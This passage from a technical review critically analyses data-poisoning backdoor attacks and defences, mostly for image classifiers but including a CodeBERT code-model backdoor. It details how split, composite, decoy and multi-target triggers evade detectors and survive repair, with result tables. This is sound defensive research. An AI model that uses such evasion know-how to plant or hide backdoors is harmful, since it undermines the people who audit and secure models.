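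A control experiment for Adaptive-Patch comes closer to testing the effect of dividing the trigger alone. It used the same four patches, still one per poisoned image, but gave every poisoned image the target label. SPECTRE, the stronger defence, was hardly affected and found 95% of the poisoned examples. SCAn found 92% and spectral signatures 63%. Spectral signatures had found 98% with an ordinary patch. The earlier variance calculation may explain the drop, since it implies that examples with different parts should be harder to find along any single direction, but the patches also differed between the two experiments.

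The number of correctly labelled examples sets the balance between success and detection. Qi and colleagues kept the 150 examples with the target label and varied the others:

| Correctly labelled examples | ASR, no defence | Found by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
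| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Beyond 200, extra examples only weakened the attack, since SPECTRE was already finding nothing.

Adaptive-Blend altered 300 images in all, twice as many as most of the ordinary attacks in the comparison. When Qi and colleagues gave six ordinary attacks 300 altered images each, SPECTRE found at least 98.7% of the poisoned examples in every case. The larger number of altered images therefore doesn't explain how Adaptive-Blend escaped detection. Adaptive-Patch altered 450 images, more than this test used.

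### Defences that don't look for groups

An attack that hides its training examples can still leave a backdoor that a defender can find or remove in the finished model. Neural Cleanse's unlearning step reduced the attack success rate to 2.2% for Adaptive-Patch and 1.7% for an ordinary patch, but left it at 72% for Adaptive-Blend and 88% for the ordinary overlay. In this test, it mattered whether the trigger was a patch or an overlay, and the adaptive design made little difference.

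Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal responses. It removed most of both backdoors, reducing the ASR to 9.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 19.5% for Adaptive-Patch, but clean accuracy dropped to about 81%. The ASR for the ordinary versions fell to 4.9% and 3.1%, so the adaptive backdoors were somewhat harder to remove.

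Xu and colleagues' BTI-DBF, published two years later, also largely disabled a backdoor designed to weaken latent separability. That result doesn't make it safe for defences to assume latent separability again.

Fine-pruning had little effect on the adaptive attacks, leaving an ASR of 99.5% for Adaptive-Patch and 77.5% for Adaptive-Blend. But it also left 88.9% for the ordinary patch, whereas Li, Zhai and colleagues had reduced a patch's ASR below 1% with the same method. They used different networks and a poisoning rate of 25% instead of 0.3%. They also skipped the fine-tuning step, because they found that a single pass through the data could restore the backdoor. The difference in ASR between the two experiments was much larger than the difference between ordinary and adaptive triggers.

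Qi and colleagues also varied the strength of the test trigger for Adaptive-Patch and recorded how often the attack succeeded and how often STRIP detected it. At the detection threshold they used, STRIP wrongly flagged 10% of clean images.

| Test trigger | ASR | Triggered images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two opaque patches | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| A different pair of patches | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| The first pair, partly transparent | 59.7% | 35.0% |
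| One opaque patch | 25.6% | 5.3% |

This is better evidence of how trigger strength affects detection than the magnitude test, because training stayed the same while the test trigger changed. The weaker triggers were harder to detect, as Vu and colleagues claim, but the ASR and the detection rate fell by different proportions. Making the first pair partly transparent reduced the ASR by about two fifths and the detection rate by about two thirds.

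The strongest trigger, two opaque patches, was the attacker's worst choice against STRIP. If both columns describe the same images, at most 1% of images with that trigger could both fool the model and avoid detection. For the partly transparent pair, the share would be at least 25%, since 60% of images fooled the model and only 35% were flagged. For the single patch, it would be between 20% and 26%.

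In the last row, one patch reached an ASR of only 26%, compared with 97.5% for two, even though no training image had contained more than one patch. Under Lian and colleagues' thresholds, 26% is too high for the parts to count as jointly required. The result suggests partial composition, unless one of the other patches reaches 80% by itself.

### Poisoning more examples to make up for a weak trigger

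An attacker can compensate for a weak trigger by altering more training examples. In Granziol and Flynn's linear model, a trigger of half the strength needs four times the poisoning rate to have the same effect.

In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) use unusual ways of writing ordinary program instructions as triggers. For instance, a program can add one to a counter with "i++", but "i=i+1" has the same effect. The model they test, CodeBERT, labels C functions as defective or not, and the trigger is meant to make it label defective ones as sound.

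Code has no obvious equivalent of a blend ratio, so a "weak" pattern here is one that the model learns poorly when few examples contain it. A pattern's strength depends partly on how rare it is in clean code. In another test by Ye and colleagues, the average ASR fell below 50% once a pattern appeared in 60% of the clean functions. The table shows the ASR for single patterns and pairs at three poisoning rates. A "do-while" loop is a less common way to repeat an instruction.

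| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ++i | 6.0% | 74.4% | 86.3% |
| i=i+1 | 9.2% | 73.1% | 88.2% |
| i+=1 | 10.9% | 77.3% | 93.2% |
| do-while loop | 31.7% | 84.8% | 89.9% |
| ++i and do-while loop | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| i=i+1 and do-while loop | 56.4% | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| i+=1 and do-while loop | 67.6% | 85.9% | 93.7% |

When the attacker altered 1% of the examples, the three counter patterns almost always failed, while at 10% they succeeded 86% to 93% of the time. Combining weak patterns also made the attack more successful, especially when few examples were altered. At 1%, "++i" and the loop together succeeded 75% of the time, about twice the sum of their separate success rates. At 5% and above, the pairs did little or no better than the loop alone.

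The table compares attacks that use different triggers. It has no results for incomplete triggers on a model trained with a pair, so it can't show whether either pattern alone would activate that model. The exact figures are also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Ye and colleagues report ASRs of 25% to 29% for the three counter patterns at 1%, instead of 6% to 11%. This may be because the model's clean accuracy on this task is only about 63%, so it labels many defective functions as sound without any trigger. The ASR depends heavily on whether those functions are counted. The attacks are weak at 1% in both sets of figures.

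A higher poisoning rate gives a defender more examples to find, but Ye and colleagues don't report how detection changes with the rate for these weak patterns. At a rate of 10%, four defences found an average of 18% of the examples poisoned with these patterns in one larger model and 21% in another. For attacks that insert useless code or alter variable names, the averages were between 52% and 66%. Some of the detections came with many false alarms. For example, activation clustering found 48% of the poisoned examples in one model but also flagged 26% of the clean ones.

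In the image experiments, reducing the ordinary overlay from 150 poisoned images to 50 lowered its ASR from 89% to 70%, yet SPECTRE still found 84% of the poisoned images. Poisoning fewer images was therefore not enough to hide an ordinary trigger. The adaptive attacks did hide their examples at low poisoning rates, but they became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues increased the number of images with the target label to 1,000, or 2% of the training set.

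## Experiments with weak parts combined in one image

In Qi and colleagues' attacks, each poisoned training image contains only part of the trigger. Other attackers put the complete trigger into every poisoned image and try to keep the model from responding to only part of it. If they succeed, a defender who recovers only one part can't activate the backdoor with it.

### Triggers made of ordinary objects

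Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, introduced the composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of things the model already recognises. For example, a face-recognition model might learn to label any picture of two particular people together as a third person, while still naming each of them correctly when they appear alone. They attacked models for seven tasks and scanned them with Neural Cleanse and ABS, which amplifies the output of individual neurons, looks for any that then force one label, and searches for a pattern that activates them. Neither scanner detected any of the backdoors.

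*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the size of the trigger. Both scanners look for small patterns, whereas a face or a car fills much of the image. Allowing larger patterns causes false alarms, because clean models respond to those too. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels resembling the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made one clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. When Liu and colleagues let ABS return patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models from a backdoor-detection competition.

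Their own method, EX-RAY, tests a recovered pattern by comparing two sets of internal features. The first is the smallest set that separates the target class from the class under attack, and the second separates attacked images with the pattern from those without it. If the sets largely overlap, the pattern is probably a natural feature of the target class; otherwise, EX-RAY treats it as a planted trigger.

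On CIFAR-10, the composite trigger was an aeroplane mixed with a car, and the target label was "bird". Liu and colleagues raised the size limit to 600 of the image's 1,024 pixels. ABS then flagged all five backdoored models, but also all 20 clean ones. EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to four and still caught all five backdoors. One recovered pattern contained wheels, which are unrelated to birds. A false-alarm rate of 20% is still high, because if one model in a hundred had a backdoor, about 95% of the flagged models would be clean.

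A trigger with only one part caused similar problems. When the trigger was the reflection of a single large picture, ABS flagged all five backdoored models but also 17 of 20 clean ones, and EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to three. The results for the composite attack therefore give little reason to think that a backdoor is harder to detect when its trigger requires two objects than when it uses one large object.

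### Two small patches and a decoy

In *SGBA*, He, Shen and colleagues (2021) returned to small patches. They split the trigger into two and gave a non-target label to training images containing only one patch. They also planted a decoy, the "scapegoat" in the attack's name. The decoy is a large pattern that Neural Cleanse recovers for the target label from a clean model, so finding it doesn't make the model look backdoored. The two real patches are too far apart for the decoy's area to cover both.

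The complete trigger succeeded on 99.7% of inputs on MNIST, 85.7% on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on GTSRB. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models with this trigger on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 10% on GTSRB, but it flagged every model with an ordinary patch. He and colleagues had raised the threshold above the usual 2 because that value also flagged 63% of clean CIFAR-10 models and 43% of clean GTSRB models. The choice of threshold hardly matters here, since the attacked models had about the same average scores as clean ones.

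The decoy seems to deserve most of the credit. He and colleagues give an example in which they also restrict where Neural Cleanse may search, in the hope of avoiding the decoy:

| Trigger | Area searched | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch, no decoy | Whole image | 4.34 |
| Undivided trigger with decoy | Whole image | 0.39 |
| Undivided trigger with decoy | Small rectangle | 1.39 |
| Two patches with decoy | Small rectangle | 0.68 |
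| Two patches with decoy | Everything outside a rectangle | 0.01 |

With the decoy in place, the undivided trigger already escaped the ordinary search. He and colleagues argue that the attacker still has to split the trigger because a restricted search would catch it whole. But the undivided trigger's index in the restricted search was 1.39, which is also below the usual threshold of 2. Splitting the trigger lowered the index further in this example, which is weak evidence that splitting was necessary.

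Other scanners did no better. TABOR, a stricter version of Neural Cleanse that also penalises scattered patterns, missed all ten GTSRB models. ABS flagged 10% of the attacked GTSRB models, the same as its false-alarm rate on clean ones, and none of the attacked models on MNIST or CIFAR-10. He and colleagues suggest that two distant patches activate more neurons, each more weakly, so ABS finds no single suspicious neuron. They compared their attack with ordinary patches that have no decoy, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

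They also evaded MNTD, the classifier trained to recognise backdoored models, by limiting how widely the model's weights could vary. MNTD detected 9% of the attacked models on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10, even though its training set included examples of this attack. The limit reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 75%, compared with 82% for a clean model.

He and colleagues left out methods that remove backdoors, such as fine-pruning, because an owner can't use them to find out whether a model has a backdoor. Their results therefore show that scanners miss the attack, but not whether removal methods would work against it.

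### What images with a single part teach the model

A model trained only on complete triggers may learn to respond to one part and ignore the rest, since that simpler rule fits its data equally well. Training images that contain only that part and keep their true labels contradict this rule, so the model has to learn a different one.

Images with a single part cover every incomplete combination of a two-part trigger, but they leave out the pairs in a three-part trigger. Suppose each of three parts shifts a linear classifier's score by 0.6, and every image has a margin of 1, so the prediction changes only when the total shift exceeds 1. One part fails and all three together succeed, with a shift of 1.8, as in the training data. But any two parts also succeed, with a shift of 1.2. If each part shifted the score by 0.4, two parts would fail, with a shift of 0.8, and all three would still succeed,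 with a shift of 1.2. Both classifiers fit the training data, and only images with pairs could distinguish them.

Xia, Hong and Wang (2024), in *CBPF*, use this kind of learning to clean a training set. They pick out some images that are probably poisoned and some that are probably clean, and add a harmless trigger of their own to both groups. They give the poisoned group one new label and the clean group another. A model trained on these images should give the "poisoned" label only to images that contain both the attacker's trigger and the defender's. Xia and colleagues then add their trigger to every training image and discard those that the model labels "poisoned". On CIFAR-10, this removed an average of 99.91% of the poisoned images across six attacks. The result shows how readily a model learns to recognise a combination, but all six attacks used undivided triggers, so it doesn't show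 how well the filter would handle a split one.

### A warp, faint noise and sharpening

In their A4O attack, Vu and colleagues combine a slight warp, a faint overlay of noise and a sharpening filter. They trained models on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and CelebA, whose celebrity photographs they sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth. The complete trigger succeeded on 99.8% to 100% of images in each dataset. Clean accuracy was 94.7% on CIFAR-10, 79.5% on CelebA and 58.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, which is about what they expect from clean models.

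When Vu and colleagues applied only one component to these models, the ASR was around 20% to 40%. They take this to confirm that the backdoor activates only when all the components are present. But Lian and colleagues would count a component as having failed only at a much lower ASR, so the figures point to partial composition. Pairs of components might work much better still, since the correctly labelled training images contain only single components.

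The components are also less weak than the design suggests. Vu and colleagues trained separate models on each weakened component alone, with these ASRs:

| Trigger used in training and testing | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | 90.72% | 93.50% | 99.96% |
| Noise | 10.62% | 99.59% | 10.87% |
| Sharpening | 93.77% | 98.99% | 99.94% |
| All three | 99.96% | 99.77% | 100% |

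Seven of the nine single-component attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, partly because Vu and colleagues look for the lowest strength at which each component still passes that mark, then increase it somewhat. The noise component clearly fell short of it on two of the datasets. The combination beat the best single component by six percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on the other two datasets. The experiment therefore doesn't show that several parts too weak to work separately can make a strong trigger together. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the model might be relying on the warp and the sharpening and ignoring the noise.

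The attack also needs to poison a large share of the training data. A tenth of the images carry the complete trigger, more than 30 times the share of images to which Qi and colleagues gave the target label in their main experiment. Vu and colleagues assume that the victim trains the model on a dataset from the attacker, so the victim could search it for poisoned images. But their tests don't include activation clustering, spectral signatures or SPECTRE.

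### Four ways a defence can turn out

Vu and colleagues conclude that A4O gets past all the defences they tried. Their tables are less favourable to the attack, because the meaning of a low or high number can depend on the defence. A defence may miss the backdoor, detect it, remove it (lowering the ASR) while keeping clean accuracy close to its original level, or remove it only by ruining the model. If clean accuracy collapses, the owner can see that the repair has failed but still has no usable model.

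The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the version with three fixed components. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 94.7% and the ASR was 99.96%. For the two input checks, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Defence | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index below 2 | Missed |
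| STRIP | Similar entropy for clean and triggered images | Missed |
| Fine-pruning | Backdoor not completely removed | Missed |
| Scaling check (MSPC) | AUROC 0.68 | Mostly missed |
| TeCo | AUROC 0.16 | Missed as designed, partly detectable with the score reversed |
| RNP | Clean accuracy 36.6%, ASR 0% | Removed by ruining the model |
| BTI-DBF, retraining the model | Clean accuracy 79.4%, ASR 1.8% | Removed at a substantial cost |
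| BTI-DBF, cleaning the inputs | Clean accuracy 90.9%, ASR 0.8% | Removed cheaply |

### When removal ruins the model

The results for reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) are the best evidence that combining the components helps the attacker. On CIFAR-10, RNP reduced the ASR of the warp alone to 19% and kept clean accuracy at 93%. It reduced the ASR of sharpening alone to 6%, with clean accuracy at 83%. RNP completely removed the backdoor for the combined trigger, but the resulting model misclassified almost two thirds of clean images.

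Even so, the combination may not be what makes RNP fail. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 36.2%, with a single trigger from COMBAT, an attack that trains a generator to design its trigger. The strength of the components also mattered, since RNP removed the backdoor from the CIFAR-10 models with weaker or stronger components and kept their clean accuracy near 94%. The failure at the intermediate strength could also be specific to that pruning run, and repeated runs would help to settle this.

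The CelebA results need even more care, because clean accuracy after RNP was exactly 27.16% for every attack in the comparison, including the three single components. Such different models are unlikely to make the same number of mistakes by chance. The most likely explanation is that each pruned model gave every image the same label, which was correct for 27.16% of them. The ASR was 100% for the warp and the sharpening filter, which fits this explanation if that label was the target. The models would then have given clean images the target label too, so the 100% would not show that the backdoor worked.

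The same problem affects Tiny-ImageNet, where RNP left A4O with an ASR of 66% but a clean accuracy of only 6%. COMBAT had an ASR of 99.97% and a clean accuracy of 0.57%, about what a 200-class model would score if it always chose the target label. An evaluator would have to measure how often the pruned model gives the target label to clean images from other classes to know how much of A4O's 66% comes from the trigger.

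### When removal works

Vu and colleagues also say that A4O gets past BTI-DBF, the feature-based inversion method of Xu and colleagues. A defender can use BTI-DBF's trigger generator either to retrain the model or to clean each input before classification. However, both defences worked against the version of A4O with fixed components. On CIFAR-10, cleaning the inputs cut the ASR from almost 100% to 0.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Retraining cut the ASR to 1.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points.

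On CelebA, retraining reduced the ASR to 9% and lowered clean accuracy by only three points. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced the ASR to 0.2% but also lowered clean accuracy from 59% to 16%.

These results fit the assumptions behind BTI-DBF. A combined trigger should violate those assumptions only if it makes the backdoor use the same features as ordinary images.

A second version of A4O replaces the fixed warp with one from a COMBAT-style generator, and it held up better. On CelebA, its ASR after retraining was 48%, compared with 9% for the fixed version, but on CIFAR-10 retraining reduced its ASR to 6%. Vu and colleagues explain that BTI-DBF works poorly against generators such as COMBAT because they optimise the trigger to resemble clean features. By that explanation, the advantage comes from how the attacker designs one component rather than from combining several.

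### Reading the input checks

TeCo's AUROC of 0.16 means that it gave the clean image a more suspicious score than the triggered one 84% of the time. Vu and colleagues present this as a complete failure, but the score could still help tell the two apart, because reversing it would raise the AUROC to 0.84. The reversed score would be much less useful on the other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.54 on CelebA and 0.60 on Tiny-ImageNet.

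A defender can't reverse TeCo in advance, because ordinary triggers raise the score. A more practical rule would flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. If the scores of clean and triggered images were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.16 would let a reversed rule catch about 41% of triggered images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. A two-sided rule with the same false-alarm rate would catch about 29%. It would miss most triggered images, but it would probably catch an attacker who needs many successful inputs.

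Vu and colleagues also tested how their extra training images affect TeCo. One kind carries a single component with the correct label. The other, which they call noise mode, carries a randomised version of a component, such as a random warp, also with the correct label. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of extra image | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
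| No images with a single component | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| No randomised images | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, TeCo detected the combined trigger almost perfectly when the training data had no randomised images. The randomised images, rather than the combination of three different techniques, protected the attack there. Qiu and colleagues found something similar when correctly labelled images with incomplete triggers made an ordinary patch much harder to detect. Smaller differences in the table deserve less weight, because the table gives 0.61 for Tiny-ImageNet while the main results give 0.40 for what appears to be the same training method.

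The scaling check, MSPC, had AUROCs of 0.68 on CIFAR-10, 0.60 on CelebA and 0.48 on Tiny-ImageNet. If scores are again assumed to be normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.68 means MSPC would catch about 16% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. So Vu and colleagues are right that MSPC works poorly, though it does better than guessing on CIFAR-10. The version with a generator was slightly easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.74 on CIFAR-10.

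Neural Cleanse missed the attack on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Vu and colleagues left out Tiny-ImageNet, where even a clean model exceeded the threshold. This result is weak evidence about combining triggers, because Neural Cleanse did barely better than guessing on a warp alone in Xu and colleagues' trials. For fine-pruning, Vu and colleagues removed neurons until clean accuracy had fallen by more than 10%, but part of the backdoor remained. They describe no fine-tuning afterwards, so this again tested only half the method.

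### Features that don't normally occur together

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, developed a check that suits combined triggers better in principle. Beatrix looks at which internal features are active together when the model classifies an input. For features i and j, with activations aᵢₖ and aⱼₖ at position k, it computes

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ · aⱼₖ

This number is large when both features are strongly active in the same places. Beatrix also computes versions with higher powers of the activations, which give more weight to the strongest ones. It learns the usual range of these numbers for each class from a small set of clean images. It treats an input as suspicious if its numbers lie far outside the range for the class the model assigns.

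Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on the composite attack in which images combining an aeroplane and a car are classified as "bird". It caught 92% of triggered images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, and its AUROC was 0.97. It also identified "bird" as the only label with a backdoor. Combining an aeroplane with a car probably activates features that real birds seldom activate together, which may make the attack detectable. Unlike the two scanners that missed this attack in 2020, Beatrix doesn't need to search for a small pattern.

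Beatrix also caught 90% of images with an ordinary warp at the same false-alarm rate. A4O uses a weaker warp, and its correctly labelled images with single components could make the relevant features look more normal, but Beatrix might still detect whatever difference changes the model's output. Nobody seems to have published a test of Beatrix on A4O, or any other independent test of the attack, so the only evidence that A4O evades defences comes from the researchers who designed it.

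## Experiments with several triggers that each work alone

If a model has several triggers that each work alone, a defender can remove one and still leave the attacker with the others. The average attack success rate can then be misleading, because the attacker needs only one working trigger.

### Ten triggers in one model

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li and colleagues planted ten types of trigger in the same model. The triggers include a single pixel, a checkerboard patch, a blended picture, sinusoidal stripes, a photo filter, a warp and a "dynamic" pattern that a generator creates separately for each image.

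In their "parallel" attack, each poisoned image carries one trigger. The triggers share one target label, move each image to the next class up, or have random targets. The table gives the average ASR over the ten triggers and four networks on CIFAR-10:

| Training images poisoned | Images per trigger | One shared target | Next class up | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
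| 1% | 50 | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

With enough poisoned images, the triggers do not weaken each other. On one network with a shared target, the ten triggers had an average attack success rate of 97.95%, compared with 97.96% when each was trained into a separate model at the same overall poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was about 93% in both cases. Success rates vary widely when few images are poisoned. At the lowest rate with a shared target, the dynamic pattern still succeeded 90% of the time, while a trigger that adds a smooth pattern to the whole image succeeded less than 2% of the time.

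Triggers can also interfere with each other. When the triggers had random targets and 10% of the images were poisoned, eight triggers succeeded at least 88% of the time, but the checkerboard patch succeeded only 52% of the time and an adversarially altered copy of it 42%. Both succeeded close to 100% of the time when all the triggers shared a target. The model probably often confused the two patches because they look alike but had different targets.

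### Triggers planted one after another or blended together

In the "sequential" attack, the model learns the triggers one at a time, and later triggers can overwrite earlier ones. The single-pixel trigger's ASR was 92% right after the model learned it, 41% after the model learned the checkerboard patch and 2% after the next trigger. Li and colleagues' formula keeps the earlier poisoned images in the training set. If the experiment kept them too, the drop in ASR is surprising, because a model that learns the same triggers together retains them all.

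An overwritten trigger can start working again. The checkerboard patch's ASR fell to 45% but returned to 100% after the model learned the dynamic trigger. Li and colleagues also report that the dynamic trigger and another optimised pattern can activate each other's backdoors, with ASRs of 79% and 94%. They suspect that such triggers have similar pixel patterns. If so, a trigger that a defender has removed could become effective again when somebody trains the model on data containing a similar trigger.

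The "hybrid" attack, which blends four patterns into each poisoned image, succeeded at least 90% of the time. By the end of training, the photo filter alone succeeded 53% of the time and the warp alone 21%, so by Lian and colleagues' thresholds the attack did not need all four patterns together. The order of blending also mattered, because each new pattern partly covers the earlier ones.

### Which defences coped

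Li and colleagues tested defences only against the parallel attack. Four methods for detecting backdoored models, including Neural Cleanse, worked well when all ten triggers shared a target label. Their AUROC dropped by nearly 50% when the triggers shifted each image's label to the next class and by about 40% when the targets were random, and none of them could identify the target labels.

The number of targets explains this better than the number of triggers, since Neural Cleanse works only when most labels are clean. If ten triggers are each assigned one of ten labels at random, they cover between six and seven different labels on average. A single trigger that moves every image to the next class would cause the same problem.

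*Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks* (2022) proposes detecting triggers without comparing labels. The defender recovers a pattern for one image and checks whether it also works on others. If it does, the pattern is probably a planted trigger, however many labels have one.

Li and colleagues gave each removal defence 500 clean images. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that easily cause errors when disturbed slightly, and the Anti-Backdoor Model (ABM) exploits interactions between triggers. The "strongest trigger" column shows the highest ASR among the ten triggers after the defence. Clean accuracy is for the models with a shared target.

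| Defence | Clean accuracy | Shared target, average ASR | Shared target, strongest trigger | Next class up, average ASR | Random targets, average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 98.2% | 100% | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 91.4% | 79.9% | 99.1% | 70.3% | 86.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 83.0% | 65.1% | 97.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% |
| NAD | 85.5% | 30.8% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 62.9% |
| ANP | 85.3% | 9.7% | 42.9% | 67.5% | 79.1% |
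| ABM | 89.5% | 23.7% | 34.4% | 49.3% | 68.1% |

When the triggers share a target, ANP has the best average result. It reduced the success rate of nine triggers to about 13% or less but left the sinusoidal stripes at 43%, and an attacker who knows all ten triggers would use the stripes. ABM does slightly better against that attacker, because the strongest trigger it leaves succeeds 34% of the time, and it keeps clean accuracy about four points higher. Neither defence comes close to removing the backdoor when the triggers have several targets.

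The table doesn't show how much of this failure comes from having ten triggers, because Li and colleagues didn't run the same defences on models with one trigger. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning left an ordinary patch with an attack success rate of 89%, even though it was the model's only trigger. Here it reduced the checkerboard patch's rate to 23%, although the model had nine other triggers.

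Li and colleagues also report a preliminary test that used unlearning to expose the backdoor and then applied a removal method such as fine-tuning or ANP. These combinations reduced the ASR to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%, which is far better than any single method in the table. However, the researchers give few details, and it isn't clear which target scheme they used.

### Triggers that nobody planted

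A model may respond to more triggers than the attacker intended. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) showed that someone who knows neither the original trigger nor the training data can construct other patterns that activate the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) that such triggers are an inevitable result of backdoor training.

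A network turns an image into a much shorter list of internal features before choosing a label, so many different images must end up with similar features. A trigger works by moving an image's features into a region where the model gives the target label. Any other change to the image that moves the features into the same region also works. Training the model to ignore the original trigger may therefore leave it vulnerable to these other changes.

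To find these other ways in, Abad and colleagues first measure how the original trigger moves the features:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Here μ_clean is the average feature vector of clean images, and μ_trig is the average for the same images with the trigger. They then search for a small change to each image that both produces the target label and moves its features along d.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 models after two repairs, NAD and the defence from *BAN*, which fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons. Guessing would give an ASR of about 10%.

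| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Overlay | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-specific pattern | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The alternatives clearly survive, though the paper's introduction overstates the result by claiming success rates above 90% after defences.

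Abad and colleagues also tested unlearning with the exact original trigger. This reduced the trigger's ASR to about chance, except when the trigger varied from image to image. Alternative triggers found before the repair often remained highly effective, and a new search on the repaired model again found strong ones.

Unlearning the alternative triggers worked even less well. On a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, the triggers still succeeded 97.7% of the time afterwards, and a new search succeeded 97.2% of the time.

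### Backdoor or ordinary adversarial example?

A simpler explanation for these results could be that the alternative triggers are ordinary adversarial examples, which are small, carefully chosen changes that can fool most image classifiers, including those with no backdoor. If so, the triggers still work after the repair because the model is fragile, and it may have been fragile before anyone poisoned it.

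Abad and colleagues recognise that a high ASR isn't enough to tell the two apart, so they use the direction d. Moving the features of clean images along d raised the probability of the target label from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's usual distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Their guided search also produced changes that followed d more closely than those from a standard adversarial search, which looks only for the target label.

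This evidence is weaker than it seems. The guided search rewards movement along d, so we would expect its results to show such movement. The direction may also not be specific to the backdoor, because genuine features of the target class raise that label's score too and could point partly the same way. When Abad and colleagues allowed the largest changes, the standard search was as successful as the guided search, or slightly more so, in all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger on one network.

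Running both searches on clean models would be a useful control. Abad and colleagues show that the original triggers work no better than chance on such models, but they don't report how often either search succeeds there. If the searches also reached 80% on a clean model, we could infer little about the backdoor from the 81% for the patch after BAN.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, do use a clean model as a reference. They identify the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor and compare the neurons' responses to triggered images across three models. For each layer they calculate

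(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

where S_repaired is the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored model, and S_clean is the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one. The average over the layers is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored model. If the similarities were 0.8 and 0.3 in every layer, the score would be about 0.71.

Zhu and colleagues found high similarity scores in repaired models even where the original trigger's ASR was close to zero, and small changes to the trigger made it work again. This supports the idea that repairs leave much of the backdoor in place. But a repaired model, unlike the clean model, starts from the backdoored model's weights, which may account for part of the similarity.

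Abad and colleagues fit each alternative trigger to a single image, as an ordinary adversarial attack does. It would also be useful to test whether one pattern works on most images. Such a pattern would look much more like a real second trigger, and they name this as a next step.

### Removing triggers from the input

A defender can also leave the model alone and clean each image before classification. TRIM, a method from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, does this using only the model's predictions:

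1. It divides the image into regions, leaving out very large ones, which probably show the main object or the background.
2. It paints over one region at a time with plausible content and checks whether the predicted label changes.
3. It marks the regions that change the label, paints over all of them in the original image and classifies the result.

TRIM also stores what earlier regions looked like, so it can recognise a familiar trigger without testing it again. The table compares TRIM with three other defences on CIFAR-10. The distributed trigger follows Xie and colleagues' design, though the experiment doesn't appear to involve federated learning.

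| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ShrinkPad | ZIP | FLARE | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 97.17% | 7.42% | 5.56% | 12.09% | 3.30% |
| Two triggers | 91.56% | 38.50% | 19.80% | 11.50% | 3.45% |
| Distributed trigger | 88.21% | 19.60% | 18.20% | 7.20% | 2.03% |
| Input-specific trigger | 98.12% | 47.30% | 31.40% | 21.60% | 16.34% |

Adding a second trigger made ShrinkPad and ZIP much less effective but hardly affected FLARE or TRIM. TRIM reduced clean accuracy by about two to six percentage points in these tests. It did worst on the input-specific trigger, which looks different in each image, making stored examples less useful and the trigger harder to isolate in one region. The tests don't include warping triggers, which have no separate region to paint over.

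Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that one trigger can mask another. If a strong trigger determines the label, painting over a weaker one changes nothing, and TRIM doesn't mark it. How serious this is depends on how the triggers work together. For an image with two patches, A and B, the method should give these results:

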